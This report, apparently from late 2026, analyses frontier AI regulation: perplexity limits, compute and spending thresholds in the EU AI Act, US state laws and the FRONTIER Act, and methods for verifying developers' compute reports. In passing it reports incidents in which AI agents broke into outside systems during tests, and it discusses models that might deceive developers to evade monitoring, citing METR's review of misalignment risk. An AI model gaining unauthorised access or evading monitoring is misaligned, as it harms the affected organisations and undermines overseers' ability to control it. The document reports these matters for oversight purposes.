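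Companies could also game perplexity. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example of a model that can never output the letter Z. The model would assign a probability of zero to any Z in the test, and because −ln 0 is infinite, its perplexity would be infinite even if it were extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might disagree about subtler ones, such as an unusual choice of training data or a new training objective.

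Larsen and colleagues worry more that companies would keep discovering better algorithms and leave them unused while a perplexity limit lasted. If a company then broke the agreement, or a thief stole the algorithms, capabilities could jump. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports a similar concern from Anthropic. Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, even on its own, if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because the delay is useful and companies could add further limits later. They would prefer one that also restricted research on pre-training algorithms, but Barnett's results suggest that this restriction would be hard to enforce with chip counts alone.

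Kaplan would combine capability scores measured after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors would work within the companies because they cannot otherwise test unreleased models. Kaplan also suggests a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model to help develop its successor. This waiting period would target internal use, which training thresholds and perplexity limits don't restrict once the model exists.

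## Reporting rules and what triggers them

The rules that governments and legislators have drafted since 2023 use five tests to decide which companies must report: the compute used to develop a model, the size of a computing cluster, the company's revenue, its spending on AI development, and the measured capability of its models.

The European Union's AI Act and California's law are in force, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has also passed one. Two U.S. federal arrangements are voluntary, and the rest are bills or proposals. Of the bills, the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, has the most detailed rules on spending. A dash in the table means the rule doesn't use that test.

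| Rule | Training compute (operations) | Cluster size | Revenue | Development spending | Measured capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | Over 10²⁶, or 10²³ on mainly biological data | Over 10²⁰ operations a second | – | – | – |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Over 10²⁵ | – | – | – | Commission can designate a model |
| California and New York laws | Over 10²⁶ | – | Over $500 million a year, for the fuller duties | – | – |
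| US executive order, June 2026 (voluntary) | – | – | – | – | Classified cyber benchmark |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text (bill) | Over 10²⁶ | – | Over $50 million or $5 billion in three years | At least $1 billion or $10 billion in three years | – |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Training cost over $100 million | – | At least $500 million a year from the system | – | – |
| Anthropic's framework (proposal) | Very large models | – | Over $500 million a year from AI, or enough spending | Over $1 billion a year, or enough revenue | – |

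Compute appears in most rows because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, although a fixed number goes out of date as algorithms improve. Revenue works mainly as an exemption for small companies. It comes from audited accounts, but it measures sales rather than risk, and a laboratory that sells nothing has none. Development spending covers such a laboratory and adds up effort across many models, but somebody has to decide which costs to include. Measured capability is closest to what governments fear. However, it requires a good test, which can only be run on a model that already exists.

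### The 2023 order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the only American rule in the table with a threshold for computing capacity. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. A company that was training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about its plans, its protections against theft, who held the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired or owned a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second had to report the cluster's location and total computing power, whatever its purpose.

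Reaching the order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second takes about 101,000 H100s at their peak speed on 16-bit numbers. But the order counted "integer or floating-point" operations, and the H100 performs twice as many 8-bit integer operations a second, so on that reading about 50,500 chips were enough. An American site with as much computing power as Huawei's Horinger campus, 81,000 H100-equivalents, would have exceeded the threshold if 8-bit integer operations counted, but not if only 16-bit operations did. A cluster of 101,000 H100s running at 30% of its peak speed could reach the order's other threshold, 10²⁶ operations, in about 39 days, so the two thresholds were reasonably consistent.

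The order also told the Commerce Department to write a rule requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented capacity to train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department proposed that rule in January 2024, and in September it proposed a second rule requiring developers and cluster owners to report every quarter. It had finished neither when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The reports were for the government only, so the order never produced a public register of clusters.

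### The European Union's notice

Europe's threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using evidence such as benchmark results, the number of users and the size of the training data.

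The European threshold is lower, and its count is broader because it includes the computation used to generate artificial training data. The FRONTIER Act's count lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications, but not the generation of artificial data. The same model could therefore have a higher official total under the European rules than under the Act.

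The AI Act is also unusual in giving officials a figure for compute itself. Developers must document the compute and energy used to train each general-purpose model, and give the documents to the Commission's AI Office on request. These figures help officials judge single models, but they don't show how much capacity a company has, and they leave out the experiments and abandoned models that take up most research compute. The law covers models offered in the EU, so a model that a developer keeps for its own research can fall outside it.

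### California, New York and Illinois

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, sees an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks, which are documents explaining how a company identifies and limits severe risks. The AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds frameworks, transparency and incident reporting in all three state laws. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires the following:

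| Who reports | What | To whom | When | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations | Short report on each new model | Everyone | By the day of release | Yes |
| The same | Critical safety incidents | State Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days | No, only a yearly anonymous summary |
| Developers that also have over $500 million in revenue | Safety framework | Everyone | Yearly review | Yes, with redactions |
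| The same | Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | State Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, unless the parties agree another schedule | No |

The quarterly summary is the most interesting item for a tracker because it covers models that a company uses without releasing them. But it describes the company's assessment of risk, not how much compute went into the models or what share of research AI systems carry out.

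New York's RAISE Act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Illinois will require a yearly independent audit from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a guide to the new rules for companies. The biggest developers do business in all three states, so they will probably build one system that meets the strictest version of each duty.

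### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

The federal government has mostly relied on agreements. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. A classified benchmark of cyber ability helps decide which models the framework covers. The benchmark avoids the problem with compute thresholds, since a model that finds dangerous flaws in software should score highly however little compute it took to train. Because the benchmark is secret, it is also harder for a developer to train a model to score just below the cutoff. But outsiders can't check which models the framework covers or whether officials apply it evenly.

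Companies may also have less choice than the word "voluntary" suggests. In the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a comparison of new bills in the weekly newsletter Transformer, describes the administration's approach as already close to licensing.

In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. Apart from Nvidia, these are the five companies whose compute Epoch AI estimates. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord deals largely with voluntary steps, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. The White House's SI Force (for "superintelligence") has since given frontier developers until 31 December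 to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. An accord needs no threshold because the government chooses which companies to invite, but this also means it doesn't automatically cover a new developer that catches up with them.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The FRONTIER Act would turn much of this into law. It starts with a test of the model and adds tests of the company, and each tier keeps the duties of the tiers below it:

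| Tier | Test | Main reporting duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model. Tell the Commerce Department about critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Publish a safety framework and a redacted yearly audit. Summarise the risks of internal use for the department every three months. Register |
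| Very large frontier developer | The same, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports to the department at least every six months |

A critical incident means theft of a model's weights, loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that increases the danger. Most reports to the department would stay confidential, although state attorneys general could opt in to receive them.

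The spending and revenue tests are easier to meet than they look because they count totals over 36 months. A company that spends $334 million a year on AI development reaches $1 billion in three years, and one that earns $17 million a year passes the revenue test. Anthropic would very probably be in the top tier. In the first nine months of 2026, it earned $33.3 billion in revenue and spent $18.9 billion on compute, much of it for research.

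Large developers would also have to join a registry. A privately held company would name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years, while a publicly traded one would name only owners of 50% or more. OpenAI would therefore have to name Microsoft, which owns about 27%, while Anthropic, which went public in November, might have no owners to name. The difference matters less than it seems, because securities rules already make most large shareholders of public companies identify themselves. Companies would renew the filing every year, and earlier if they transferred a frontier model to a new owner. Operating without a filing would cost $10,000 a day, a small sum for a company that spends billions.

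The registry would help an official who worries about a foreign government buying into a developer, but it would add almost nothing to a count of AI investment. A developer has to work out its spending to know which tier it is in, yet the filing includes neither that figure nor the number of chips the developer has.

The U.S. House of Representatives text would also have a new Commerce Department official review its thresholds every two years, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. The official could only raise them, which is odd because better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which also uses 10²⁶ operations, would let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition but require Congress to approve it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill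 before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those models would not need public reports under the July text, but the company would still need audits and quarterly summaries because of its larger models.

Trahan has since revised the bill. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the July text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and its sponsors had the California, New York and Illinois laws in mind. Under the revised version, as described in Trahan's summary of 19 November, the bill would set minimum standards and states could keep stronger rules. By 29 November nobody had published the full revised text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*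 (2026), so the spending tests may still change. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

### What counts as development spending

The bill defines AI-related development expenditures as amounts a company pays or incurs that are "attributable to artificial intelligence development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation". The definition applies whether the company records these amounts as expenses or assets. The list doesn't include serving customers and isn't limited to frontier models.

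Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, has proposed a narrower definition that relies on accounting categories. The choice of definition can decide which tier a company is in. For example, a developer might buy $1.5 billion of chips, expect them to last five years and use them for research 40% of the time. It might also spend $500 million over three years on research staff and rented computing.

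Under the bill, the developer would find it hard to deny that 40% of the purchase, or $600 million, was attributable to development. That would bring its total to $1.1 billion, enough for the large tier. American accounting rules treat chips that have other uses as an asset and count only their yearly loss of value as a research expense. That expense would be $120 million a year, or $360 million over the three years, bringing the developer's total to $860 million.

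Accounting categories have the advantage that auditors already check them, and a company that understated its research spending to avoid regulation would also be misleading its investors. But these categories treat similar companies differently. A developer that rented the same chips instead of buying them would record the whole cost as it paid. International accounting standards, which many foreign companies use, also require companies to treat some development costs as assets, while American rules usually treat them as expenses. The bill's wording avoids these differences but leaves the meaning of "attributable" open to dispute. A hyperscaler that buys chips for research, advertising and cloud customers would have to choose how to divide the cost, because the bill doesn't specify a method.

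The bill counts the money of a developer's affiliates, but it defines an affiliate as a company that controls, or is controlled by, another "through such intermediary". Read literally, that leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. This is probably a drafting error, but it could matter for a laboratory inside a large company.

### Three invented developers

Three example companies make the tests easier to judge. The first is a laboratory that spent $2 billion on AI development last year and has no revenue. It has trained a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations and uses that model only for its own research. The second is a firm with $8 million in revenue that downloads an open model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, retrains it on virology data with another 10²² operations and sells it to biologists. The third is a retailer that earns $60 billion a year and has spent $4 billion in three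 years on forecasting, warehouse robots and a shopping assistant. Its largest model took 10²⁴ operations to train.

| Rule | Laboratory | Small firm | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | Reports its run, and its cluster if large enough | No report | No report |
| EU AI Act | No notice unless it means to offer the model in the EU | No notice | No notice |
| California's law | Lighter duties only | Unclear | No report |
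| FRONTIER Act, July text | Lighter duties only | Unclear | No report |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic's framework | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The laboratory is the most worrying result. It spent twice the FRONTIER Act's threshold in a single year, but the bill also requires revenue, and money from investors isn't revenue. The laboratory would have to report a critical incident, but it wouldn't need a safety framework, an audit or quarterly summaries of the risks of internal use, although internal use is all it does. It would enter the higher tier only after it started selling something, or if a parent company's revenue counted towards its total. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework Anthropic published in June 2026 avoids this by requiring either revenue or spending. The FRONTIER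 Act could easily be changed to do the same.

Both California's law and the FRONTIER Act add the compute of the original model to the compute of later changes, so the small firm's virology model is a frontier model with slightly more than 3 × 10²⁶ operations. But the duties fall on whoever "trained" it, and it is unclear whether that includes a firm that retrained somebody else's model with 10²² operations, at a cost of about $22,000. If it does, a firm with $8 million in revenue faces penalties of up to $1 million a day under the FRONTIER Act. The Commission's guidance on the EU AI Act is clearer. Whoever modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute, and the firm used about one ten-thousandth of that threshold. The threshold spares thousands of harmless businesses, but it also misses a firm whose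 model could be much more dangerous than the one it downloaded.

The retailer easily meets both money tests for the large tier, but it has no obligations because it has never trained a frontier model. This is sensible, since demand forecasts don't help anyone build a weapon. The result could change if the retailer fine-tuned the same open model as the small firm to improve its shopping assistant. If fine-tuning counts as training, the retailer would become a large frontier developer, because the spending test includes all its AI spending, even on warehouse robots. It would then need a safety framework, a yearly audit and a registry entry. Limiting the spending test to general-purpose models would help, and so would Europe's one-third rule.

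### Regulating companies or models

These cases are part of a longer argument about what a frontier rule should apply to. In 2025 Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating companies instead of individual models, with the companies chosen by a test such as yearly spending on AI research. Much of the risk comes from company-wide practices, such as how well a company protects its weights and what it does with unreleased systems. A company can't avoid this kind of rule by splitting its work into many models just below a compute threshold. The rule also exempts a university or start-up that trains one large model but has no large research programme.

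The AI Kill Switch Act shows how a reporting rule tied to particular systems can miss incidents. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require operators to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could order a system to slow down or stop. But the bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems that companies offer to others. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it.

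Its cost test would also weaken as chips get cheaper. At $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation, $100 million buys about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than half the American compute threshold.

Company-based rules don't cover a small firm with a virology model, and they can cover large businesses whose AI is harmless unless a second test excludes them. For example, a proposal from Representative Pramila Jayapal would require any AI company valued at $1 billion or more to seek a charter from Congress. Its framework doesn't define "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), so a large retailer that uses AI could not tell whether it needed a charter. Valuation is also an unstable test, since it rises and falls with the stock market.

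Most of the rules combine a compute test, which identifies frontier developers, with a money test, which determines how much each one must do. This works well for OpenAI or Anthropic, which would qualify under almost any definition. The disagreements are about borderline companies, which can be excluded by missing either test. A laboratory can be excluded because its revenue is too low, and an efficient developer because none of its models reaches 10²⁶ operations. A spending test that applied on its own, limited to general-purpose AI, would cover both. Small specialised models would still need a separate rule based on what they can do.

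### Limits on growth and on use

Two bills from around Thanksgiving go further than reporting. On 3 December Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing advanced models. Independent verification organisations would do much of the checking, as under the FRONTIER Act. A licence application could contain a lot of information, but it would arrive when the model was ready for release, months after the developer had spent the money on it and perhaps after the developer had begun using it internally.

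Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal as well as external deployment. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. Their plan also includes safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties, and it leaves states free to adopt stronger protections, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

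More unusually, the draft would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their capabilities grow or limit the inputs to frontier development. CAISI could also set minimum levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on inputs would be hard to run without a definition of safety research. Suppose a developer used 600,000 H100-equivalents for development and CAISI let it increase that by 50% a year, making its limit for the next year 900,000. If safety research counts towards the limit, every chip the developer uses for safety research is one it can't use to compete, so it has a reason to do less of that research. If safety research is exempt, the developer has a reason to relabel capabilities work as safety.

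The FRONTIER Act's spending definition doesn't separate safety spending from other development spending. A developer's whole research budget counts towards the $10 billion threshold, including what it spends on evaluations and security. The state laws and the EU AI Act don't require a breakdown either. A regulator could receive every report these rules require, all of them accurate, and still not know whether a developer spends 2% or 25% of its research budget on safety.

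California may be the first government to regulate how developers use their compute. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom's recommendations include letting the state cap the computing power a company uses for AI research done by AI systems. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. Wiblin argues that such limits must be in place within about nine months to matter. Most of the federal SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, and the president, who has resisted rules that might hinder the industry, would first have to sign it.

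California's cap would depend on a count of the compute that AI systems use for research, including in experiments they start. The state's quarterly summaries of internal risk don't require that count.

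## Checking that developers' reports are true

Reporting rules depend on figures that developers supply. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on companies' own compute figures. None has an independent technical way to check those figures or to confirm that a company has declared every large training run.

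Developers have reasons to distort the figures they report. Reporting less training compute can keep a model under a threshold, and reporting a larger share for safety work looks good to regulators and customers. Two honest companies can also report different figures for the same work if one counts a model's practice attempts as training and the other counts them as inference.

Companies also make plain mistakes about their own systems, and preparing records for outsiders can expose them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to outside organisations' computers during security tests. The company had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what the models did. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed some transcripts, and the company noticed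 the gap only in August, while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation group. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The main ways to check a developer's report differ in what they can confirm and how much they expose:

| Method | What goes in | What it can confirm | Intrusiveness | Readiness |
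|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | Chip-hours, chip types, network use | How much a customer rented, and roughly what kind of work it did | Low, since the cloud company already has them | Works today |
| Power and satellite data | Meter readings, images of cooling equipment, heat | That a large site exists and roughly how hard it is working | Low from outside, higher with meters on site | Works today for rough estimates |
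| Site inspection | Visits, chip counts, serial numbers | Which chips are there and whether they are running | High | Works today |
| Re-running samples of work | Code, data and saved results | That declared jobs were what the developer said | High, unless a sealed system does it | Research |
| Outside auditors | Internal documents, data and interviews | Whether the company's evidence supports its claims | High | Works today if the company cooperates |
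| Whistleblowers | What employees know | Concealment, mislabelling and motive | Low for the company's systems, but risky for the person | Works today, unpredictably |
| Records made by chips | Operation counts, signed statements about code, signal times | Amount of computation, code used, location | Moderate | Location soon, the rest research |

### Records that other companies already hold

Cloud companies bill by use, so they already know how many hours each customer ran its chips, which chips they were and how much power they drew. These records are a good check on OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent almost all their capacity, because a false figure would have to match the supplier's records as well as the developer's to go unnoticed. They don't cover data centres that a developer owns, and if a developer rents from several suppliers, somebody has to combine the suppliers' records to get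 its total use.

Usage patterns can suggest what kind of work a customer is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Even at that accuracy, most flagged jobs could be something else if AI training is rare. Suppose 20 of a cloud company's 1,000 large jobs are AI training runs and the classifier mislabels 5% of each kind. It would flag 19 of the training runs and 49 of the other jobs, so only 28% of the flagged jobs would be training runs. A regulator could justifiably ask about all 68 flagged jobs, but it could not punish anyone on this evidence. Nobody has systematically tested how well the classifiers work when customers try to disguise their jobs.

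Electricity meters can add evidence that doesn't come from the computing industry. Training BLOOM, an open language model, used an average of about 150 kilowatts, roughly as much as 100 H100s with their servers. A run that small would be lost in the normal variation in a 100-megawatt site's power use, but a frontier run would be noticeable.

A power meter may also show what kind of work the chips are doing. Pre-training keeps thousands of chips working in step, so their power use is high and peaks at the same moments, while inference tends to use less power and vary less. The Institute for Progress says that early evidence suggests the two may be easy to tell apart when nobody is hiding anything, but it is an open question whether the method would still work if someone deliberately disguised the workload. Power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and no published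 study gives a false-alarm rate.

### A balance check

Nuclear inspectors compare the material that a plant has declared with the material they can account for. A regulator could do something similar with computation:

unexplained compute = (chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation) − declared compute

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 H100-equivalents for 30 days. If each performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at full use and utilisation is 35%, the chips perform about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. If the developer's declared work adds up to 5 × 10²⁵, about 4 × 10²⁵ is unexplained. That is enough for four training runs at the European threshold of 10²⁵, but less than half of one at the American threshold of 10²⁶.

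The answer depends heavily on the guess about utilisation:

| Utilisation (%) | Total compute (10²⁵ FLOP) | Unexplained (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| 25 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| 35 | 9.1 | 4.1 |
| 40 | 10.4 | 5.4 |
| 45 | 11.7 | 6.7 |

An error of five percentage points changes the gap by 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the European threshold. The gap is about a third smaller at the 30% that Sastry and colleagues assume than at 35%. At 19%, there is no gap.

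The regulator can avoid much of this problem by counting chip-hours instead. The 100,000 chips had 72 million chip-hours available. If records show that the declared jobs used 40 million, then 32 million are unexplained, whatever the utilisation was. Chip-hours also help to test the declaration. If a developer claimed to have spent 65 million chip-hours on 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that would imply a utilisation of about 21%, and an auditor could ask why it was so low.

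An unexplained remainder does not prove that the developer hid a training run. Chips break down and sit idle between jobs, and the developer may have left customer traffic out of its declaration. If a tenth of the chips were out of service all month, the remainder at 35% utilisation would fall from 4.1 × 10²⁵ to 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Repeating the check every month would help, because losses from breakdowns and idle time should stay fairly steady, while a large undeclared run would make the remainder jump.

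### Inspecting sites and re-running work

Inspectors can verify how many chips a site has. Without inspections, the balance check relies on the reported number. Visits need no new technology, but they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The strongest form of auditing in the taxonomy combines short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception, but its proponents call it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

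Inspectors can't tell what chips are computing just by seeing them run. One way to check is to re-run a random sample of the declared work and see whether the results match. The Institute for Progress compares this to a tax audit, where the chance of a check deters cheating even though nobody examines every receipt. Re-running a thousandth of the 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the example would take about 1,650 H100-equivalents for a day. Re-running tests only the work the developer declared, so inspectors also need a balance check to show whether the list is complete.

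Re-running work normally requires the developer's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. The institute would have an automatic system re-run the work without giving the other party access to the code or data. It also describes "AI inspectors", trusted AI systems that would read a company's sensitive files, give a minimal answer such as "the agreement was not breached", and then lose their memory of the files. A company might mislead such a system, so the institute would look for agreement among several methods.

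### Records made by the chips themselves

Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, memory accesses and power use. But these counters were designed for debugging and are accessible through the chip's built-in software, so they are good evidence only when the owner cooperates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to spread widely enough. If work began in January 2027, they would come into wide use between mid-2032 and early 2035.

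Some chips also contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can produce a signed statement about the code it ran. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that it ran a particular safety test, or that a training run stayed below a limit, without revealing the model. According to the April 2026 taxonomy, existing versions on AI chips do not cover work spread over several chips, and a frontier training run uses thousands. A developer could also save snapshots of the model during training so that a verifier can repeat parts of the training. Protocols for doing this securely are still at the research stage.

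Checking a chip's location is closer to practical use. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds cannot have come from more than 1,500 kilometres away. A network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, according to one analysis. The Chip Security Act, a bill that the institute supports, would require location checks to prevent smuggling. These checks would help export-control officials, but they would not show what a chip was doing.

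One objection to all these mechanisms is that a chip's owner can tamper with it. According to the taxonomy, imperfect protection is enough if tampering would cost an ordinary company more than complying, and if tampering by a government would leave evidence that inspectors could find.

Progress also depends on the people who work on technical verification of AI compute, and the Institute for Progress estimates that there are barely 50 of them worldwide, even on an optimistic count. It wants CAISI and the industry to lead a consortium that would lend researchers hardware and build a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could verify. It also suggests a contest in which teams would run small clusters under mock agreements and win prizes for breaking the agreements undetected or for proving that another team has. The institute concedes that the contestants would not match the skill of a top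 intelligence service.

### Why volume is easier to check than purpose

Large-scale computation leaves evidence in chip sales records, electricity meter readings and satellite images of cooling equipment. A developer that misreported how much it used would have to falsify all of this consistently to avoid detection. There is far less evidence of what the computation was for, and nearly all of it is in the developer's own code, data and conversations.

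The institute's mock agreements vary in how hard they are to verify. Power use might be enough to check a rule that allows only inference and forbids pre-training. Checking a ban on running a particular model requires knowing which model the chips are running. Checking that a model doesn't answer questions about making viruses more dangerous requires some inspection of the questions. The institute doubts anyone could verify the hardest rule, which allows reinforcement learning only to improve alignment. A minimum share of compute for safety research would be nearly as hard to verify.

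Access to a company's internal data does not always settle why its models are improving. METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's data and staff, trying to work out why the company's models were improving faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR's best guess was that much of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

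### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic show how much an outsider's conclusions depend on access. The reviews covered risk and speed of progress, not a compute report, but an auditor of compute would face the same problems.

In August, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning behaviour that their developers did not intend. METR published its assessment on 20 October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing.

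Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been too reassured, even if every sentence in it was true. The reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, but they could not establish whether that evidence was complete, because they were working from a document the company had written.

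METR had much more access for two further reports, both published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. ETV Bharat quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

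The companion report estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR gave Anthropic a full version of about 100 pages. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of important evidence it could not discuss. METR said the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

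Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would worsen the risks METR fears. This is a good reason not to publish the details, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a second reviewer or a government evaluator, who could test METR's judgement without releasing anything.

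Anthropic announced a separate arrangement with METR on 15 October, three weeks before those reports appeared. According to McCandlish, work on the reports had begun well before the arrangement. It gives six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish without approval, apart from limited redactions of such things as customer data and some details of model design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Evaluators on a lower tier still need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training details as examples of information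 that the company will show to evaluators but not to the public.

Even when an evaluator has access, there is still the question of who should pay it. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although they let it use their models for free. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for a similar role, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that nobody should examine a company from inside while doing other significant business with it. These arrangements are still voluntary, even after the companies' accord with the White House, so a developer could end the access of an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

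### Whistleblowers

Employees can report things that meters and documents may not show, such as a manager's instruction to relabel a project as safety work. Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's 20% compute pledge came from people who had seen how the company treated its safety team. Their evidence cost the government nothing, but it was mostly anonymous and came after the damage was done.

Whistleblowers also choose what to speak about. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in 2026 and publicly accused the leading companies of carelessness. The passages Mowshowitz quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* are about the companies' culture. They give reason to examine OpenAI's reports more closely, but they don't identify a false figure that an auditor could check.

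California's law protects employees who reasonably believe that their company's activities create a catastrophic danger or break the law. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from May 2025, would better protect people who report security weaknesses, legal violations or dangers to the public. Neither clearly covers someone who knows that a company has inflated its safety share in a voluntary report, since the false number may be neither dangerous nor illegal. Requiring companies to report this share would also make it easier to protect people who expose false figures.

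### Checking between countries

Within one country, a regulator can demand records and a court can punish false ones, so the Institute for Progress thinks domestic enforcement may be feasible without new technology. Governments that distrust each other have no such court. The institute expects that a reliable agreement between them today would require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres.

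Poor verification tools push governments towards cruder rules, because a ban on all large training runs is easier to check than a limit on automated AI research. The institute warns that "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. The tools that a narrower treaty would need most, such as secure metering on chips and proof of how a developer trained a model, are among the least developed.

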